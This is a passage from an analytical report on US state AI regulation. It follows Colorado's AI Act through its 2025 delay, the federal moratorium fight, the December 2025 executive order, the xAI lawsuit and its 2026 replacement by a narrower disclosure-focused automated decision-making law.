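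The shift was partly due to pressure from outside the legislatures. Bloomberg Government points to White House efforts to override state AI laws and to lobbying by the technology industry. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon and OpenAI, was among the groups that urged Colorado to drop its audit mandates.

Lawyers disagree about how much disclosure will achieve. Jennifer Betts, who advises employers, thinks legislatures agree that the best protection is to tell people what a company is doing. Adam Klein, who represents workers, doubts that a notice will protect many people when AI is already in so much of what they use. But he thinks information could accumulate until companies have to answer for discriminatory tools.

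Klein's doubt seems well founded for discrimination in particular. A notice can help an applicant find an error in her own file, but it does not show how the tool treated the other 299 applicants. The yearly reviews in Colorado's original Act were supposed to find patterns of discrimination across applicants.

Stricter rules have continued to appear in narrower fields. Colorado's HB 1139, passed in 2026, bars health insurers from refusing coverage based only on group data that an AI system produced, and requires a qualified person to decide when AI recommends a denial. Engine, which advocates for startups, expects companies to face more such rules, varying by state and industry.

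New York is the main state still considering the broad approach. Its Senate passed S 1169 and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026. The bill would prohibit the use of high-risk systems that discriminate or have not passed an independent audit, which is stricter than Colorado's Act ever was. A second New York bill, A 768, was closer to Colorado's original Act and would have required risk management policies and regular impact assessments. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed A 768 as failed on 3 August and did not list S 1169 among New York's enacted laws.

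## The delay, the federal moratorium and the replacement law

Colorado legislators postponed the Colorado AI Act in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026. A few weeks before the replacement, a company sued to stop the state from enforcing the Act. Congress had already considered stopping all states from enforcing AI laws.

These events have different legal effects. A delay postpones the law's duties, while a rewrite changes them. The moratorium in Congress would have left Colorado's law on the books but prevented anyone from enforcing it. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff asks a judge to find the law unconstitutional, and the judge may suspend enforcement before ruling.

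### The case against the moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the ten-year moratorium into the 2025 budget bill. The bill's definition of AI included software that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition would cover resume screeners and credit models, the kinds of tools Colorado regulated.

The May 2025 Brookings commentary quotes this definition and describes the Colorado Act, but does not explain how the moratorium would have affected the Act. At one point it calls the proposal a moratorium on states "enacting their own laws". A ban on enacting laws would have spared Colorado's, which had passed a year earlier, but the House text barred enforcement, so it would have blocked Colorado's law too.

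The commentary starts from the premise that federal agencies faced threats to their independence, had limited resources for enforcement and served an administration with little interest in consumer protection or civil rights. It gives no example of a case that an agency dropped, so in May 2025 readers had to take much of this on trust. The premise looks stronger now, because in December 2025 the president told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to argue that federal law overrides some state AI laws.

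The next premise is that states traditionally act where Congress has not. According to the commentary, Congress has generally deferred to states on many issues, and states can usually add their own protections. This is a reason for Congress not to override the states, but it doesn't limit Congress's power to do so.

The commentary argues that a blanket ban would "halt oversight on privacy and civil rights" without federal rules to replace it. The lack of a replacement is the best argument against the moratorium. But "halt" is too strong, because the House text exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology. The commentary itself describes attorneys general in California and New Jersey applying such laws to AI.

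The commentary concedes that state laws form "a patchwork of uneven mandates" and that Congress should lead on national standards. It therefore disagrees with many supporters of the moratorium only about what should happen until Congress acts.

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported a pause because he wanted one national standard and thought that several years would give Congress time to write it. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was among 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group.

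Polis had a fair point about the patchwork of state laws, since a company that sells one hiring tool in 20 states would rather follow one set of rules. But the pause would have helped companies at once, and consumers only if Congress then passed a law, which the moratorium did not require. The moratorium might even have made a federal law less likely, because conflicting state rules give companies a reason to ask Congress for one. A shorter pause with a federal law attached would have been easier to defend.

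Congress has been slow to act so far. In July 2026, more than a year after the moratorium debate began, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) were still calling for legislation in another Brookings commentary, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*.

The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the budget package, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Denford and colleagues' January 2026 study calls this the defeat of a bill, but senators removed one provision from a much larger bill. Opposition to preemption was also weaker than the margin suggests. Dawson and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several lawmakers had supported the moratorium, and they expected the fight to continue. Less than a year after the vote, the draft Great American AI Act proposed a narrower form of preemption.

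### The August 2025 delay

Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in 2024 despite what he called "reservations", and he and other leaders immediately began calling for changes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Legislators failed to amend the act in the regular 2025 session. They tried again in a special session that began on 21 August, where several competing bills died.

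The bill that passed, SB 25B-004, moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Colorado Presses Pause on its AI Act* (2025) reports that the bill went to the governor after a final vote on 26 August, and that legislators acted out of concern about the law's effect on innovation. The delay resolved none of the disputes about the law's content, but it gave legislators the whole 2026 regular session to try again to resolve them.

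The August commentary by Dawson and colleagues does not mention the special session, which Polis had already called and which began three days later. They wrote that the Act was "set to go into effect in 2026", which remained true after the delay. They discuss only a federal threat to state AI laws, but the first successful move against Colorado's law came from within the state.

The January 2026 study does not mention the delay either, even though it came out five months later. Its theory that inactive states lack capacity or political will does not explain well why Colorado, a wealthy state with a Democratic governor, postponed its own law.

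In the March 2026 follow-up, Denford and colleagues guess that AI bills may stall in rich, Democratic-leaning states because powerful technology companies persuade legislators to slow them down. This explanation fits Colorado better. It was written about bills, but companies can also press legislators to delay an enacted law with a distant start date.

### The executive order

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. Colorado's was the only state law it specifically mentioned, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold federal broadband money from states that had them. It also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. According to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research organization, the order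 also directed two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order said that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results", as quoted in Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). The concern has some basis, because a company worried about a gap between groups might adjust its scores to close it, even if the scores had been accurate.

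But the Act required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, not equal results. The complaint also depends on the unadjusted scores being accurate. In Wilson and Caliskan's experiment, the resumes were identical except for the names, so any difference in a model's scores was an error, and correcting it would have made the results more accurate.

Colorado initially went ahead with its law despite the order, as Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported the following week. The Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts at a January 2026 webinar for state legislators thought the order created administrative obstacles but would probably end up in court.

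Brookings authors disagreed about what the order did. Denford and colleagues wrote in January that it effectively "consolidates AI authority at the federal level", though they thought its eventual impact was hard to assess. In April, Bains, Chohlas-Wood and Kinsey (2026) wrote in *States can—and should—regulate AI in criminal justice* that it had "no preemptive power whatsoever". They are right about the law, because a president cannot cancel a state statute by order. The order could only tell federal agencies to try other ways of overriding state laws, which Bains and colleagues expected to fail.

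Bains and colleagues expected the Justice Department's lawsuits to rely mainly on the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that primarily stops states from favoring their own businesses. Most state AI laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so this argument would be hard to win. Another version of the argument is that a law's burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Bains and colleagues respond that the Supreme Court is divided over that test and that AI companies can adapt software to different markets.

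They argue that conditions on a federal grant must relate to the grant's purpose, and that deregulating AI does nothing to expand internet access, which is the purpose of the broadband money. They also doubt that the FTC could show anything deceptive about a law requiring AI systems not to discriminate.

They concluded that "states should not be deterred". They never mention the Colorado AI Act, although it was the only law the order named as a target and their article uses a mistaken police stop in Colorado as an example of AI's harms. They also admit that defending a law takes time and money. A state with the better legal argument can still decide that a law its governor dislikes isn't worth defending.

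### The xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado in federal court on 9 April 2026, a week before Bains and colleagues published their article. The suit relied mainly on the First Amendment, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. xAI's lawyers also called the Act "unconstitutionally vague" and said it failed to define key terms, KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026) reported.

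The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it "obligates AI developers and deployers to discriminate". That obligation is hard to find in the text. The Act let companies use AI to widen an applicant pool for the sake of diversity, but did not require it. The department could argue that liability for unequal impact pushes companies to treat groups differently, but that would be an incentive rather than an obligation, and the reasonable care standard weakened it.

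The department also said the Act would disproportionately burden small businesses and start-ups. The claim is more plausible for start-ups that build AI systems, because the Act's small-business exemption covered only deployers.

On the day the department intervened, Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act for the time being, and a magistrate judge ordered a halt to enforcement on 27 April. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, calls this the first legal victory for the Justice Department's task force. The department got the result it wanted, but according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the court did not rule on the merits and halted enforcement because a new bill would probably replace the Act.

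No court decided whether Colorado's law was constitutional, and the department's equal protection argument was not the one Bains and colleagues had answered. The episode therefore doesn't test their prediction that such lawsuits would fail.

### The replacement law

The plan to rewrite the Act predated the lawsuit. Polis set up a working group in October 2025, and its proposal became the basis for SB 26-189. The General Assembly passed the bill on 12 May 2026 and Polis signed it two days later, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from the federal government and industry. Industry and the governor had pressed for changes long before the executive order, so federal pressure probably affected the timing and final terms more than the decision to rewrite.

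The new law applies to automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that someone uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. It covers largely the same kinds of decision as the old law. The main changes are in what companies must do:

| Subject | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Replacement law (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No separate duty; existing state anti-discrimination law applies |
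| Risk program, impact assessment and annual review | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
| Notice of the technology's use | Required | Required |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Required |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | "Meaningful" review on request |
| Federally regulated companies | Some conditional exemptions | Those exemptions removed |
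| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix many violations |

Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that deployers must still keep records for three years. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a report from a Taiwanese news service, says that developers must still tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data.

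The rejected applicant in the earlier hiring example would keep most of her rights, but the employer would no longer have to check its rankings for wider patterns of discrimination.

The new law is stricter in some respects. It applies to more financial and health care organizations, and it bars developers and deployers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). In discrimination suits under existing state law, developers and deployers share liability according to their fault, but a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended.

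Alston & Bird notes that the new law has no small-business exemption, but the old exemption mostly covered work that no deployer has to do now.

Goodwin compares the new system to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law that lets people see and dispute the data in their credit reports. This is a good comparison, and it shows how far Colorado has moved from the EU AI Act, because a credit-reporting model relies much more on individuals to notice and challenge mistakes.

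### Whether Colorado will enforce the law from January 2027

As of early December 2026, the replacement law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August and a revised version on 6 October, and held a public hearing on 26 October.

Much depends on what "materially influence" means. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, which it can influence by ranking, scoring or recommending people, among other ways. The attorney general's office asked for comments on a low and a high threshold for "more than trivial". A tool that ranks 300 applicants for a recruiter who reads only the top 20 should meet both. It is less clear whether a tool that summarizes each application for a recruiter who reads them all would do so.

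Business groups and consumer advocates wanted opposite changes. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked the office to narrow a presumption about when a tool has material influence. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay together called for stronger rules.

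Crenshaw also wanted companies to have at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules, which he expected only shortly before the law takes effect. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups. Weiser's office kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

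Crenshaw objects that this statement does not bind the attorney general. He is right, and Weiser's second and last term ends in January 2027, so a successor will make nearly all the enforcement decisions. The statute gives companies firmer protection. Until 2030, a company has 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A company that makes an honest mistake and corrects it is therefore unlikely to face penalties in the first months.

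The xAI lawsuit makes the new law's status less certain. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, wrote on 8 October that enforcement was suspended because of the case. However, the April order stopped the state from enforcing the 2024 Act and does not necessarily suspend the new law. EPIC thought in May that the replacement might make xAI's claims moot. The new law no longer includes the duty to prevent discrimination that xAI objected to, but a First Amendment challenge to the required notices and explanations is still conceivable.

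Replacing the Act has not ended the federal government's objections. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new administration proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state repealed it. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC does not consider the narrower law enough of a change. Langehennig, in *Why Colorado replaced its AI discrimination law with a transparency requirement*, also thinks the federal government might challenge the new law. If it does, the state will have to defend its requirements for notices, explanations and human review, which are easier to justify than the duty it repealed.
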